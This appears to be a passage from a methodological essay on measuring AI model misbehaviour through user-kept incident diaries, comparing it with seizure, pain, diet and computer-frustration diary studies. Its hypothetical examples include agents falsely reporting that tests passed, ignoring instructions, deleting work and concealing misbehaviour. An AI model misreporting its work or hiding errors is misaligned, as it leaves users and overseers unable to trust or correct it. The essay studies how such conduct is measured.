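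One response is to recruit people who report well. *The value of self reported variables in epilepsy monitoring*, a review of electronic tools, found that a subgroup of patients was more accurate and more compliant than the rest. Such a panel would give more accurate counts, but its members may also use AI differently, for instance by checking an agent's work more often and stopping it before it does damage. Their incidents would then not be typical of ordinary users.

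### Back-filling

Seizure studies check whether an event happened, while other studies check when participants wrote their entries. In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries*, Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2003) asked people with chronic pain to rate it at three set times a day for 21 days. Some filled in paper diary cards kept in a binder that secretly recorded when it was used. The researchers could then compare the times written on the cards with the times the binder was used.

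Participants handed in cards for 90% of the assigned times, about 57 of the 63. The binder's record shows that they had completed cards on time for only 11%, or about seven. They did not open the binder on 32% of all days, yet they handed in more than 90% of the cards for those days. They had filled in most of the cards at some other time and written down the assigned time. Researchers call late entries of this kind back-filling.

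In the same study, people who used an electronic diary completed 94% of their entries on time. This diary stamped each entry with the actual time and had other features to encourage compliance, so it differed from the paper diary in more than its medium. Some of the researchers also worked for Invivodata, which supplied electronic diary software. This is a reason for caution about the size of the electronic diary's advantage, but it does little to explain why participants' cards had entries for times when the binder was closed.

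Reminders alone did not make the paper diary reliable. In a follow-up trial, 27 people with chronic pain wore a wristwatch that signalled the start of each half-hour window for an entry. Participants reported making 85% of the entries inside the window, but the diary's sensors confirmed only 29%. Actual compliance was higher than in an otherwise identical trial without the watch, but it fell over the three weeks.

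An electronic diary that accepts late entries can't ensure prompt ones either. *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations* reports on 34 people with Parkinson's disease who recorded their symptoms for every half-hour on an electronic diary. The 18 more diligent participants made their entries after an average delay of about an hour, and 15 others took more than four hours. Unlike with a paper diary, researchers could see the delay. In drug trials for rheumatoid arthritis, participants could fill in the electronic diary form only during a set period each day. According to *Use of daily electronic patient-reported outcome (PRO) diaries in randomized controlled trials*, this prevented them from filling it in for another day.

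A form that accepts only today's events suits a daily question, but in an incident diary it could lose valid incidents. For example, a user might discover on Thursday that an agent made a false report on Monday. The user's entry needs to record both when the misbehaviour happened and when the user found it. The software can add the time of writing.

Unlike the pain diary, an incident diary has no assigned times for entries, so an empty one is hard to interpret. In *Enabling endpoint development for interventional clinical trials in individuals with Angelman syndrome*, carers of people with the syndrome, a genetic disorder that often causes seizures, had an app that let them log a seizure but not confirm that there had been none. Carers reported no seizures during the study for 24 of 41 people with a history of epilepsy. The researchers could not tell whether these people had been free of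 seizures or their carers had stopped using the app.

### What people remember

A one-off survey relies on memory far more than a diary does. *Unseen yet overcounted*, by Wong, Hannon and colleagues, compared both with EEG recordings. Patients estimated their monthly number of seizures before home monitoring, then kept a diary during it. In 234 recordings from people with epilepsy, seizure frequency on EEG correlated with the diaries but not with the survey estimates. The typical survey estimate was too high by about four seizures a month, while the typical diary was off by 0.01.

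This comparison favours the diary more than it should. The diary and the EEG covered the same few days, but the survey asked about a usual month. If a patient's seizures come in clusters, a correct monthly estimate can differ greatly from a rate based on one week. The diary's total could also have near-zero error even if patients recorded the wrong events, because missed seizures and false reports can cancel out. In the larger set of home recordings from the same service and the same two years, patients missed most of their seizures and reported many episodes that were not seizures.

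The survey result is at least a reason not to assume that people relying on memory only underreport events. People asked for a monthly figure probably give a rough impression instead of counting individual seizures, and that impression can be too high. If AI users who had one alarming incident say that their agent misbehaves "all the time", a survey could overestimate misbehaviour while a diary kept by the same users underestimated it.

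Memory also affects estimates of exposure, the denominator of an incident rate. Phones log how long people use them, so researchers can check self-reports of screen time. In *Likes and impulsivity*, 71% of participants overestimated their screen time, 17% underestimated it and 12% chose the right range. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of self-reports came within 5% of the logged time.

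In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, while their phones logged 102. Dividing a correct count of incidents by the reported minutes would give a rate 30% too low. But *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* describes a systematic review in which studies found under-reporting about as often as over-reporting, so researchers can't fix this by multiplying everyone's answer by the same factor.

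Shorter recall periods seem to make self-reports more accurate. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 495 adolescents had their phones tracked for three weeks and then reported their recent use of social media. On average, these reports did not differ significantly from the logs, while reports for the past year did. But the recent reports correlated only moderately with the logs. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, but researchers who want to compare individual users' incident rates need an accurate measure of each person's exposure.

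The closest evidence for AI use is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025). It compared the survey answers of 24 people with 24 chat histories that users had exported and donated. Session length and number were roughly similar in both, with about 2.5 more sessions a week in the survey. Prompt length differed, with paragraph-length prompts 54 percentage points more common in the survey and one-line prompts 42 points more common in the logs. The logs also covered more kinds of task, typically four, compared with two in the survey.

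Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their own history, so the thesis can't show that any particular person misremembered, and the samples were small. But the pattern suggests that people remember sitting down to use ChatGPT and overlook the short follow-ups that make up much of a session. That would be a problem for an incident diary, because the model could misbehave in any of those follow-ups. If a participant makes 500 requests, remembers 300 and logs three misbehaviours, the rate would appear to be ten per thousand instead of six. Taking the number of interactions from the exported history avoids this error and leaves the participant with only the incidents to record.

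### What a better diary can fix

Better diary software mainly helps with the last two steps, remembering and recording. Time stamps expose late entries, a form on the phone shortens the delay, and a nightly question lets participants confirm that nothing happened. This matters for an AI diary because an annoyed user in the middle of a task may well postpone the entry and then forget it.

Reminders do little to help people notice incidents or judge them correctly. Daily reminders did not help Hoppe and colleagues' patients, and an app with reminders caught no more seizures than a paper diary did. Teaching participants what to look for might help more. Zabler and colleagues recommend explaining the typical signs of a seizure to patients, though they did not test this. In an AI study, researchers would need to teach participants before the diary begins, because doing so partway through could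 create a false trend.

A second observer can also miss many incidents. In *The silent witness*, Moraes, Cook and Nurse (2025) studied home videos of 650 events in 76 patients. Nearby relatives or carers did not appear to recognise 57% of the epileptic seizures, though they were more likely to acknowledge seizures that involved movement. A colleague who glances at the same agent's closing report may be no better placed to notice misbehaviour than these witnesses were to notice seizures. Going through the session's full log would be closer to what a specialist does when reading the EEG.

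### Rereading the transcript

The parallel with epilepsy is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI users can find incidents they missed by rereading the conversation. A seizure can impair the awareness and memory that the patient needs to report it, and it leaves the patient nothing to look back at, so a reminder to fill in the diary can't recover a seizure the patient missed. An AI user is awake during the misbehaviour, and the conversation usually remains on the screen or in the history. For example, if an agent ignores an instruction to ask before installing software and the programmer doesn't notice, the programmer can reread the session that evening, find the instruction and the installation, and log the incident.

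It is uncertain how much rereading would recover. It can help users find misbehaviour that is in the text, but an agent's false statement that all the tests passed looks the same on a second reading. To expose it, users need a record of the agent's actions, like the one Yang and colleagues used, but a chat history may contain only the messages. Users can also overlook visible evidence, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did.

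AI use may also have a counterpart to the difference between waking and sleeping. A programmer who approves each command has a chance to see misbehaviour as it happens, while one who leaves the agent to work alone overnight sees the result and a summary. If users catch far fewer incidents in unattended work, a shift towards longer unattended tasks would lead to fewer diary entries, just as moving seizures into sleep would. Nobody has measured this difference for AI, but researchers could at least ask participants to note whether they were watching.

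In another respect, the parallel is too optimistic: an AI system can conceal its misbehaviour from the user, and a seizure can't.

The transcript also has to work as a reference record, and even EEG is an imperfect one. Cook, Richardson and Schulze-Bonhage (2026), in *When seizure counts are not seizures*, note that some seizures on an EEG have no visible signs, while some visible seizures leave no clear trace on it. Long recordings also take a lot of work to read. Viana and colleagues used software to find likely seizures, but its sensitivity varied so much between patients that experts had to read some patients' recordings in full. An automated search of AI transcripts could likewise be more accurate for some users than for others, which would distort comparisons between them.

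Reading a transcript requires more interpretation than reading an EEG. EEG specialists look for known patterns of brain activity, whereas a transcript reviewer has to decide what the user's instructions meant and whether the agent acted against them. The user may know something that isn't in the transcript, such as a rule agreed in an earlier session, so when a diary entry conflicts with the transcript, the reviewer should ask the user before counting the entry as false.

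## What repeated reporting does to the reporter

Keeping a diary may tire people, make their answers more mechanical, change how they use the system or shift their idea of what counts as misbehaviour. Researchers who check a diary against transcripts in the first week can therefore apply the result to the fourth only if participants still report in the same way.

### How long people keep logging

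Neely and Ström's study of unpleasant sounds and smells also shows how soon people stop logging. Participants were unprompted and unpaid, and only 37 of 104 logged anything. Among those who did, the first and last entries were on average 20 days apart for people who considered themselves sensitive to sounds or smells, and eight days apart for people who did not. The longest span was 51 days, in a logging period of three months.

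An entry took about a minute or less, so the work of filling in the form can't fully explain why people didn't log every event. Of the 28 people who logged some events and missed others, 19 said they forgot and six said they lost motivation.

Fatigue is only one possible reason for the decline. Neely and Ström note that participants may also have met fewer unpleasant sounds and smells, or become more selective about reporting them. The empty diaries were just as ambiguous. Of the 67 people who logged nothing, 28 said they had experienced nothing that qualified, but at least 16 said they had experienced something that did.

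The mix of people reporting also changed. After the sixth week, the less sensitive group made very few entries, while the sensitive group still made some. If AI diaries follow this pattern, the later entries will come mostly from the people who mind misbehaviour most, and they may use AI differently from those who stopped reporting.

Even a diary lasting about a week can lose entries. Ziesemer, König and colleagues (2020), in *Occurrence of and Reasons for “Missing Events” in Mobile Dietary Assessments*, asked 183 people in three studies to photograph everything they ate for eight days. The number of entries fell by 0.11 to 0.14 a day, from about four at the start to nearly one fewer by the eighth day. In each study, between 80% and 92% of participants admitted to failing to record at least one meal or snack, although two of the studies sent reminders.

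Most of the decline came from snacks, and much of it occurred between the first and second days. People keeping an AI diary might similarly stop recording minor incidents first. A user who has already logged three small false statements may not bother with a fourth but would still log a deleted project. The model would then seem to misbehave less often but more seriously.

### What prompts and pay can do

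Studies that prompt and pay participants get far more answers. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) sent 315 US adults five prompts a day for a week, and participants answered 93% of them. The researchers lent everyone a phone, repeated each alarm twice and paid up to $200, depending on how much of the study each person completed.

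People can also keep responding to prompts for four weeks. In *Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Businelle, Hébert and colleagues, 2024), 411 people completed 83.8% of their scheduled forms over 28 days. They earned $102 on average. Completion was only about one percentage point lower in the second fortnight than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

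Businelle and colleagues also tested whether a lighter schedule would improve completion. They randomly assigned participants to two or four prompts a day, and to forms of 15 or 25 questions. Completion was 82.4% with two prompts and 84.5% with four, and 84.5% with the shorter form and 82.4% with the longer one. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the effects of fixed versus random timing or of two ways of paying participants.

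The experiment could have missed differences smaller than 10 to 12 percentage points, and it did not test very long forms or ten prompts a day, so it doesn't show that researchers can ask for as much as they like. Its researchers also excluded 69 people whose phones had failed to deliver at least ten prompts and five who had completed no forms. Still, the systematic review *Mobile Crowdsensing in Ecological Momentary Assessment mHealth Studies* also found almost no relationship between the number of prompts a day and the share that participants answered.

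The evidence on form length is less consistent. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (Cook, Walker and colleagues, 2025) pooled nine studies with 454 participants and found lower response rates where each prompt had more questions (correlation −0.43). But the studies also differed in the age and health of their participants, so the number of questions may not have been the cause. Businelle and colleagues assigned form length at random, so their result is better evidence, at least for forms of 15 to 25 questions.

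Of 104 people, 37 logged at least one event, while 93% of prompts were answered. This contrast exaggerates how much prompting would help an incident diary, because a participant can answer every prompt and still leave out an incident.

A 90-day pilot study in Uganda combined scheduled prompts with self-started reports (Beres, Mbabali and colleagues, 2022, *Acceptability and feasibility of mobile phone-based ecological momentary assessment and intervention*). Participants received two prompts a day and a weekly one, and were also asked to report whenever they smoked, drank alcohol, ate fruit or vegetables, or had sex with someone other than a long-term partner. Staff lent them phones, trained them, checked their submissions every other day and contacted people who fell behind, mainly in the first month.

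Of 50 participants, 48 stayed to the end, and the typical one answered 66.5% of the prompts. All 48 also sent self-started reports, although only answers to prompts counted towards a bonus. People can therefore keep logging for three months with this much support. But Beres and colleagues had no independent record of what participants ate, drank or smoked, so they couldn't tell what share of events the self-started reports captured.

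### Careless answers

People can keep answering prompts while paying less attention to the questions. Psychologists use the term "careless responding" for answering without regard to a question's content, for example by giving the same answer to everything. In their 2026 review of repeated self-report, Stone and colleagues describe a study of 706 adults who took 32% less time to complete a form by the end of a week, with most of the drop coming within the first nine prompts. Practice could explain that, since people learn where the buttons are. But in another study cited in the review, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in seven days.

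People may answer less carefully over time even if they respond just as often. In Cook and colleagues' nine studies, the response rate stayed near 80% as the days passed, but in the second half of each person's participation, answers varied less and were more often close to that person's usual answer. Cook and colleagues treated such answers as careless. Some were probably honest, because a person whose days are much alike should give similar answers.

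Carelessness can create a false downward trend if the easiest answer is "no". On a nightly form about AI misbehaviour, "yes" would probably lead to a request for details, while "no" would end the form. Suppose careful participants would report 100 incidents across 1,000 completed forms. If 3% of answers are careless and all of those are "no", the forms will show 97 incidents. If the careless share rises to 8%, they will show 92. The model would seem to have improved by about 5%, a small error compared with the loss of entries when people stop logging.

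Random answers would instead raise the count. If careless participants chose "yes" half the time, the forms would show 112 incidents at 3% carelessness and 132 at 8%, because most of the days they answered carelessly had no incident. An event-contingent diary is less prone to this, since a careless participant is more likely to skip an entry than to invent one.

### High first reports

People often report more, or more extreme, experiences the first time they are asked than later, even when nothing else has changed. Researchers call this initial elevation. Blozis (2024), in *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*, looked for it in three US samples of 1,321, 726 and 782 people. Interviewers phoned participants on eight consecutive days, and Blozis compared the first day with the eighth, which fell on the same day of the week. In all three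 samples, people were more likely to report joint pain and fatigue on the first day.

These results are relevant to incident diaries because the questions had yes-or-no answers, like the question of whether a model misbehaved. The effect also seems to return after a long break. The people in the sample of 726 had all been in the first sample. Interviewers phoned them again years later, and their first reports after the break were high again.

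People started on different days, so it is unlikely that their pain and fatigue were really worse on the first day. Blozis also describes experiments in which Shrout and colleagues randomly varied when students began a diary before an exam. The first reports were the most extreme whatever the starting date, and the effect was stronger for feelings than for hours spent studying. Reporting that an agent deleted a file is closer to reporting hours of study, while deciding whether its explanation was misleading requires more judgement. Initial elevation might therefore affect reports of deception more than reports of deletions.

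Initial elevation does not appear in every study. Stone and colleagues cite a multi-study analysis that found little consistent sign of it in mood reports, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* reports none. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

If participants report fewer of the incidents they see as the study goes on, the model can appear to improve. For example, they might log 15 incidents in the first week and 10 in each later week, even though the model misbehaves equally often throughout. If the developer released an update at the end of the first week, the update would appear to have prevented a third of incidents.

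Discarding the first few days would remove the drop, but the remaining entries would not necessarily be more accurate. The high early reports may be exaggerated, or people may report fully at first and then leave things out. For AI diaries, comparing entries with transcripts could show which is happening.

### When monitoring changes behaviour

People who record their behaviour may start to change it. Toledo and colleagues describe a ten-day study in which women at raised risk of heart disease took about 796 more steps on the first day than on later days. In another study, older adults sat less for the first two or three days and then returned to their usual habits. Both changes were brief and in a direction that participants probably thought healthy.

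Answering questions can also make people pay more attention to themselves. In Businelle and colleagues' experiment, 84.6% of those who completed the final survey said answering the prompts had made them more aware of their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. But greater awareness need not lead to different behaviour, and several studies have found little or no change.

The longest of these studies, *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment* (Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues, 2023), followed 132 people for a year. They answered an average of 1,062 randomly timed prompts each about eating, mood and surroundings. They also completed a questionnaire about restraint, overeating and hunger at the start, after six months and after 12. Their scores changed during the year, but the changes were unrelated to how many prompts they had answered.

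This is evidence against a steady effect that grows with every prompt, but it doesn't rule out other effects. The weight-loss programme already had all participants monitor their food, weight and exercise every day, so a few more questions may have added little. The outcomes were also self-reported. Cajita and colleagues did not test for changes over shorter periods, so they would have missed a burst in the first few days like the one in the step counts.

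More frequent prompts did not have a larger effect in a shorter experiment either. Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine prompts a day for a week. Mood showed no overall trend in either group. Students in both groups became more certain about how they felt, by a similar amount. No group went without prompts, so the experiment can't show that the prompts caused this change.

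A diary keeper could become more confident in telling misbehaviour from honest error without becoming more accurate.

The earlier studies that Ottenstein and colleagues reviewed also had mixed results. Most found no effect of repeated questions on pain, stress or drinking, but some found increases in alcohol use or in the misuse of prescription drugs. The effect seems to depend on the behaviour and the people, so researchers cannot use the extra steps or the unchanged eating scores to predict how much an AI diary would change the way people use AI.

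### When only the reporting changes

A diary can also show a trend when behaviour has not changed. Detecting this requires an independent record over the same period, which studies of mood and pain usually lack. Toledo and colleagues had one because their 315 participants wore thigh-worn accelerometers, which measure movement, for the whole week.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to report on either the previous five minutes or the previous 120 minutes. At each prompt, participants estimated how long they had been active and how long they had been sedentary. The researchers compared each answer with the accelerometer's record of the same period. People in both groups reported much more activity than the accelerometer recorded:

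| Period covered by each report | Excess on first day (minutes per hour) | Excess on fourth day | Excess on seventh day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 15.2 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| 5 minutes | 20.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |

In the 120-minute group, the excess shrank by about a fifth in the first four days and then partly returned, while the accelerometers showed little change in how much people moved. This group's reports of sedentary time also drifted. In the five-minute group, the researchers found no statistically detectable drift in either measure, and the difference between the two groups was significant.

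The five-minute reports overstated activity more than the 120-minute reports did, but their error was steadier, so they would have shown a trend more accurately. A researcher with only the 120-minute reports could have concluded that participants became less active in the first half of the week, even though it was mainly their reporting that had changed.

Toledo and colleagues suggest that participants may have changed their idea of what counts as activity, or that an initial wish to look active may have worn off. They suggest that fatigue may have caused the later rebound. They did not measure any of these, so the cause is uncertain. The study also lasted only a week and had no unmonitored group. If wearing the device made people move more by about the same amount each day, the accelerometers would have shown no trend.

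An evening form about the whole day covers much more than 120 minutes. If a longer window makes reports drift, evening reports of AI misbehaviour could drift at least as much. An entry made straight after an incident is more like the five-minute report, but the participant still has to decide whether the incident counts.

People's standards for what to report can change with repetition. Stone and colleagues describe research in which people who answered anxiety questions many times came to set a higher bar for calling themselves anxious. A severe event can have a similar effect by changing what the top of a scale means to someone. A person whose agent has deleted a week's work may afterwards consider a false claim about a test too trivial to log.

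### How an AI diary might change its keeper

These studies measured steps, meals, symptoms and moods, so their findings apply to AI use only by inference. They make it plausible that keeping an incident diary would change both how people use a model and what they report about it. Four changes seem especially likely to matter.

A diary keeper might check the model's work more often, for instance by opening files that an agent claims to have edited, and so notice more misbehaviour. Judging by the step counts, this extra checking might be greatest in the first few days.

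A participant looking for misbehaviour might also provoke it, for example by asking an agent to finish an impossible task to see whether it claims success. A transcript would confirm the misbehaviour, but it would not have happened in ordinary use.

Third, the participant might delegate less. Writing down several incidents may make someone reluctant to leave an agent alone with a long task. Dividing entries by interactions does not correct for this if people withhold the risky tasks.

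A diary keeper's standard for what counts as misbehaviour might change. Someone who has agreed to log incidents may feel obliged to find some, and may start to record clumsy answers and honest errors. Others may get used to false claims, or tired of writing about them, and start to leave them out.

The size of these effects is unknown, but the earlier example of model A shows how they would work. The model misbehaves in 2% of 10,000 interactions, participants log 20% of those cases, and the false-entry rate is 0.1%. The table changes only the participants' behaviour, using invented amounts:

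| What participants do | Interactions | Misbehaviours | Entries | Entries per 10,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Check more, so that noticing rises from 70% to 90% | 10,000 | 200 | 61 | 61 |
| Add 200 traps, a quarter of which succeed, and log every success | 10,200 | 250 | 100 | 98 |
| Do half of the long tasks themselves | 9,000 | 140 | 37 | 41 |
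| Lower the bar | 10,000 | 200 | 94 | 94 |
| Tire and make only half the usual entries | 10,000 | 200 | 25 | 25 |

The row on long tasks assumes that 2,000 of the original interactions are long tasks with a misbehaviour rate of 6%, and that the other 8,000 have a rate of 1%. In the row on lowering the bar, participants judge 90% of the misbehaviours they notice to count, up from 80%, and the false-entry rate rises to 0.5%.

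A few traps raise the count substantially because participants know exactly when to look. They log every successful trap but only one in five ordinary misbehaviours. Lowering the threshold for logging an incident also almost doubles the count, but mostly by adding false entries.

Several of these changes could happen in the same study and hide each other. If participants became better at noticing misbehaviour but recorded a smaller share of what they noticed, the count might stay level. A steady count would therefore not prove that either the model or the reporting had stayed the same.

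Having the same people use two models would not always keep the comparison fair. Tiredness might reduce the entries for both models equally, but participants could become more cautious only with the model that has caused trouble. In the table, model A's true misbehaviour rate falls from 2% to about 1.6% of interactions when participants do half of the long tasks themselves. A rival with a rate of 1.6% that gave users no reason for caution would then look equally good, although model A would misbehave 25% more often on the original mix of tasks.

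Transcripts could help researchers tell these changes apart. If participants lower their threshold for reporting, reviewers will confirm a smaller share of entries. In the example, this share, the precision, falls from 80% to about 48%. If participants set traps, reviewers will confirm most entries, but the transcripts will contain unusual requests. To tell whether participants have become better at noticing incidents, reviewers would also have to read sessions with no entries and check whether participants missed fewer incidents than before.

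The accelerometer study had no record of how people moved before it began. AI researchers may be able to avoid this problem, because many AI users have a chat history from before they join a study. With permission, researchers could compare the length and type of tasks in the weeks before the diary with those during it. This could show whether participants had begun to delegate less or test the model more, even if the change began on the first day and lasted throughout the study.

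## Diaries of computer trouble and of AI use

Computer trouble resembles AI misbehaviour more closely than seizures or snacks do, because the person keeping the diary was trying to get something done with the system when it failed. Researchers have run diary studies of computer trouble since the early 2000s. Their best-known result is the share of computer time that people lose to frustrating problems, which has fallen from about half to between 10% and 20%. Changes in the diaries may explain much of that fall.

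### How much time people lose to computer problems

Ceaparu, Lazar and colleagues (2004), in *Determining Causes and Severity of End-User Frustration*, asked 59 students to use a computer as they normally would for at least an hour and to fill in a paper form whenever something frustrated them. Students also sat beside 52 other people and filled in the same form about them. For each problem, they recorded the minutes spent solving it and any further minutes spent recovering lost work. On average, people lost about 50% of their time at the computer to these problems.

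In *User Frustration with Technology in the Workplace*, Lazar, Jones and colleagues used the same kind of diary with 50 people at work and paid them $25 each. The participants spent an average of 5.1 hours at the computer and lost about 43% of their time.

In *Frustration*, Hertzum (2010) thought these figures almost too large to believe and repeated the study with 21 computer science students. The students lost 27% of their time, 16% to trying to fix problems and 11% to redoing lost work. In *Frustration*, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023) reported a larger study, for which they recruited people online and analysed the diaries of 234 who logged their problems for one hour in 2021. These people lost between 11% and 20% of the hour.

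Computers probably became more reliable over those two decades, but the instructions changed too. Ceaparu and colleagues had asked every participant for at least three reports. The average was 3.4, so most participants probably stopped at or near the minimum. Someone who had had only one real problem after an hour could either report something trivial or carry on until there were three.

Carrying on would also inflate the figure. People who ran into three problems quickly would have short sessions and therefore very high rates. If problems arrive at random and everyone stops at their third, the average of their individual rates is 1.5 times the true rate.

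Hertzum and Hornbæk dropped this requirement. They did not mention frustration when recruiting, and participants could report that nothing had gone wrong. Of the 234 participants, 86 (37%) logged no problems and 131 logged exactly one.

Reminders caused a different error. The software prompted participants after ten minutes without an entry, and some filled in the problem form to say they had not had a problem. The two researchers read all 207 reports and removed 22, mostly for this reason. Counting the reports without reading them would have given a total 12% too high.

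### What the published percentages hide

The diaries also differed in length and in how researchers averaged the results. The table shows the published figures alongside rates calculated from the totals in each study:

| Study | People | Average session | Problems per person | Problems per hour | Time lost, average of individual percentages | Time lost, total minutes lost divided by total minutes of use |
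|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceaparu and colleagues | 111 | 2.6 hours | 3.4 | 1.3 | 50% | 45% |
| Lazar and colleagues | 50 | 5.1 hours | 3.0 | 0.6 | 43% | About 28% |
| Hertzum | 21 | 1.7 hours | 2.4 | 1.4 | Not given | 27% |
| Hertzum and Hornbæk | 234 | 1 hour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 11–20% | 11–20% |

The office workers of 2002 and 2003 logged fewer problems per hour than the people Hertzum and Hornbæk studied in 2021. A likelier explanation than computers getting worse is that people file a few reports and then stop, however long the session lasts. In the first three studies, the average session ranged from 1.7 to 5.1 hours, but the number of reports per person stayed between 2.4 and 3.4. The studies covered different people doing different things, so comparing them can't prove this. If AI users do the same, a four-week diary will show a lower rate of misbehaviour than a one-week diary of the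 same model.

The last two columns differ because averaging individual percentages gives a person with a short session as much weight as a person with a long one. Lazar and colleagues' participants lost 43% of their time by the first method and about 28% by the second, which is almost the same as Hertzum's 27%. Hertzum could not identify a reason for the gap between the two studies, but the method of averaging could account for most of it. (Both of Lazar and colleagues' figures appear to leave out a single hardware problem that one user said had cost 18 hours. Including it would raise the second figure to about 35%.)

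The same choice arises with AI incident rates, where it can matter much more. Suppose one user logs one incident in 10 interactions and another logs one in 990. The average of their individual rates, which describes a typical user's experience, is about 5%. Pooling their logs gives two incidents in 1,000 interactions, or 0.2%, which describes the model's behaviour per interaction.

Participants also had to estimate the time they lost, and a few estimates had a large effect. One of Ceaparu and colleagues' participants reported losing 600 minutes to a 20-minute internet outage, explaining that the provider's service had long been bad. Leaving out the five people with the largest losses lowers the students' own figure from 50% to 39%. Counting only the time spent solving problems lowers it to 28%.

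In Hertzum and Hornbæk's one-hour study, 33 reports recorded a loss of more than an hour. Some participants had trouble setting the hours on the form to zero. The average loss was 11% if the researchers reset the hours and kept the minutes. It was 20% if they counted each of these reports as a full hour, so a fault in one field of the form made the upper estimate almost twice the lower one.

Ceaparu and colleagues had one check on their result. People who reported their own problems lost 50.1% of their time, and people whom students observed lost 49.9%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods shared their main sources of error. The observers, like the self-reporters, had to file at least three reports, and they relied on what the person beside them said. Neither method recorded what had gone wrong in the computer.

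All four studies let participants decide what was frustrating. This makes sense for a study of frustration, but the entries contain little evidence about who or what was at fault. Hertzum and Hornbæk's participants logged slow computers and crashes, but also a flat battery, games that were too hard and a file that one participant couldn't find after renaming it.

### Whether users can recognise their own incidents

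Usability researchers have tested whether users can find problems in software without an expert watching. Castillo developed one method in *The User-Reported Critical Incident Method for Remote Usability Evaluation* (1997). Users press a button and then fill in a form when they meet a "critical incident", which is an event during a task that shows something significant about how usable the software is, usually a problem.

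*Trusting Remote Users… Can They Identify Problems Without Involving Usability Experts?*, by Castillo and Hartson, describes a test in which 24 students who were not studying computer science carried out six searches in an online film database. Each student first received a five-minute overview and about 20 minutes of practice, and half also watched a training video. The experimenters recorded every screen, went through the recordings twice and found 97 incidents, of which the students had reported 66 (68%). The students also reported eight incidents that the experimenters could not see in the recordings.

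Students reported a larger share of the serious incidents than of the minor ones. Castillo and Hartson say students reported 77% of the medium- and high-severity incidents, but their breakdown by severity covers only 55 of the 66 reports. Students and experimenters agreed on the severity of 55 reports, so the breakdown probably left out the 11 on which they disagreed. The experimenters also state that 26 of the 31 missed incidents were of low severity. That leaves five misses among the 52 more serious incidents, so students reported about 90% of those and 42% of the minor ones.

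The students did much better than the patients in the epilepsy studies, partly because of the conditions. They had just been trained, worked alone in a quiet room for about an hour and knew they were there to find problems. The incidents were also mostly things that hindered them, such as a search that did not work, whereas an agent's false report that a task is complete does not hinder the user at the time. The recordings may also have shown the students opening the report form, which would have pointed the experimenters to some of the incidents they were supposed to find independently.

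Students were told to report problems immediately, but they sent 70% of their reports after finishing the task. They tended to wait longest to report the most severe problems, about four and a half minutes on average. Castillo and Hartson had planned to save the last two minutes of screen activity whenever a user pressed the button, but found that this clip would usually have missed the incident. An AI diary that saved only the last few messages would have the same defect, so it would be safer to save the whole session.

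Students took an average of 5.4 minutes to write each report, while the experimenters had expected three. Most said that reporting did not interfere with their tasks, perhaps because the problem had already interrupted them. But they asked for a shorter form for minor problems, and for a list of their earlier reports because they could not always remember what they had reported. One student was so used to trying things four or five times that they might forget the first failures. People who routinely ask an AI model to try again may also forget its failures.

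### Comparisons with laboratory testing

Later studies compared user reports with conventional laboratory tests, in which specialists watch people use the software and think aloud. Bruun, Gull and colleagues (2009), in *Let Your Users Do the Testing*, gave 40 students nine tasks in the email program Thunderbird. Ten students worked in the laboratory. The others worked at home after reading written instructions, and each group of ten used a different way of reporting. Bruun (2013), in *Developer Driven and User Driven Usability Evaluations*, gives the results:

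| Method | Problems found | Critical problems | Problems also found in the laboratory | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 46 | 20 | – | 61 hours |
| Critical incident reports | 13 | 10 | 11 | 8 hours |
| Online forum | 15 | 9 | 13 | 9 hours |
| Diary over a longer period | 29 | 11 | 15 | 19 hours |

Each home method found about half as many critical problems as the laboratory did. The diary found more problems than the other two home methods, but almost all of the extra ones were less serious. It collected 18 of these less serious problems, and the incident reports collected three. With ten people per group, some of these differences could be due to chance.

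The laboratory results cannot serve as a reference record for the diaries, because different people took part. A problem missing from the diaries may never have happened to the ten people who kept them, and a diary entry can be accurate even if the laboratory group did not run into the same problem. Bruun calculates a "validity" of 52% for the diary, which is the share of its problems that the laboratory also found. This differs from precision, which researchers could calculate only by checking each entry against a recording of that user's own session.

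These comparisons also counted distinct problems, so a fault that ten people hit counts once. A developer who wants a list of things to fix needs only one report of each fault, but measuring an incident rate requires counting all ten. A method can therefore be good at finding distinct faults and poor at measuring how often they occur.

*Investigating the Effectiveness of Applying the Critical Incident Technique* compared trained users who reported incidents remotely with users who reported them in a laboratory. The only measured difference was that laboratory users reported more good experiences with a voice interface. Working remotely therefore seems to have made little difference to what people reported.

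That study asked for good experiences as well as bad ones, which helps show whether fatigue caused a fall in reports. Reports of bad experiences generally fell over time, but reports of good ones did not show the same decline. Users more likely learned to avoid the problems than grew tired of filling in the form, since fatigue should have reduced both kinds of report. An AI diary could use the same check by asking participants to log occasions when a model admitted a mistake or asked before doing something risky. The check isn't perfect, because people may tire of reporting bad experiences sooner than good ones.

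### Using undo to mark the moment

Researchers can look for actions that people take when something has gone wrong, instead of waiting for them to report it. Akers, Simpson and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, using SketchUp, a 3D modelling program. Thirty-five people spent 15 minutes drawing either a bridge or a furnished room. The software recorded every undo and erase, and participants could also press a button to report a problem.

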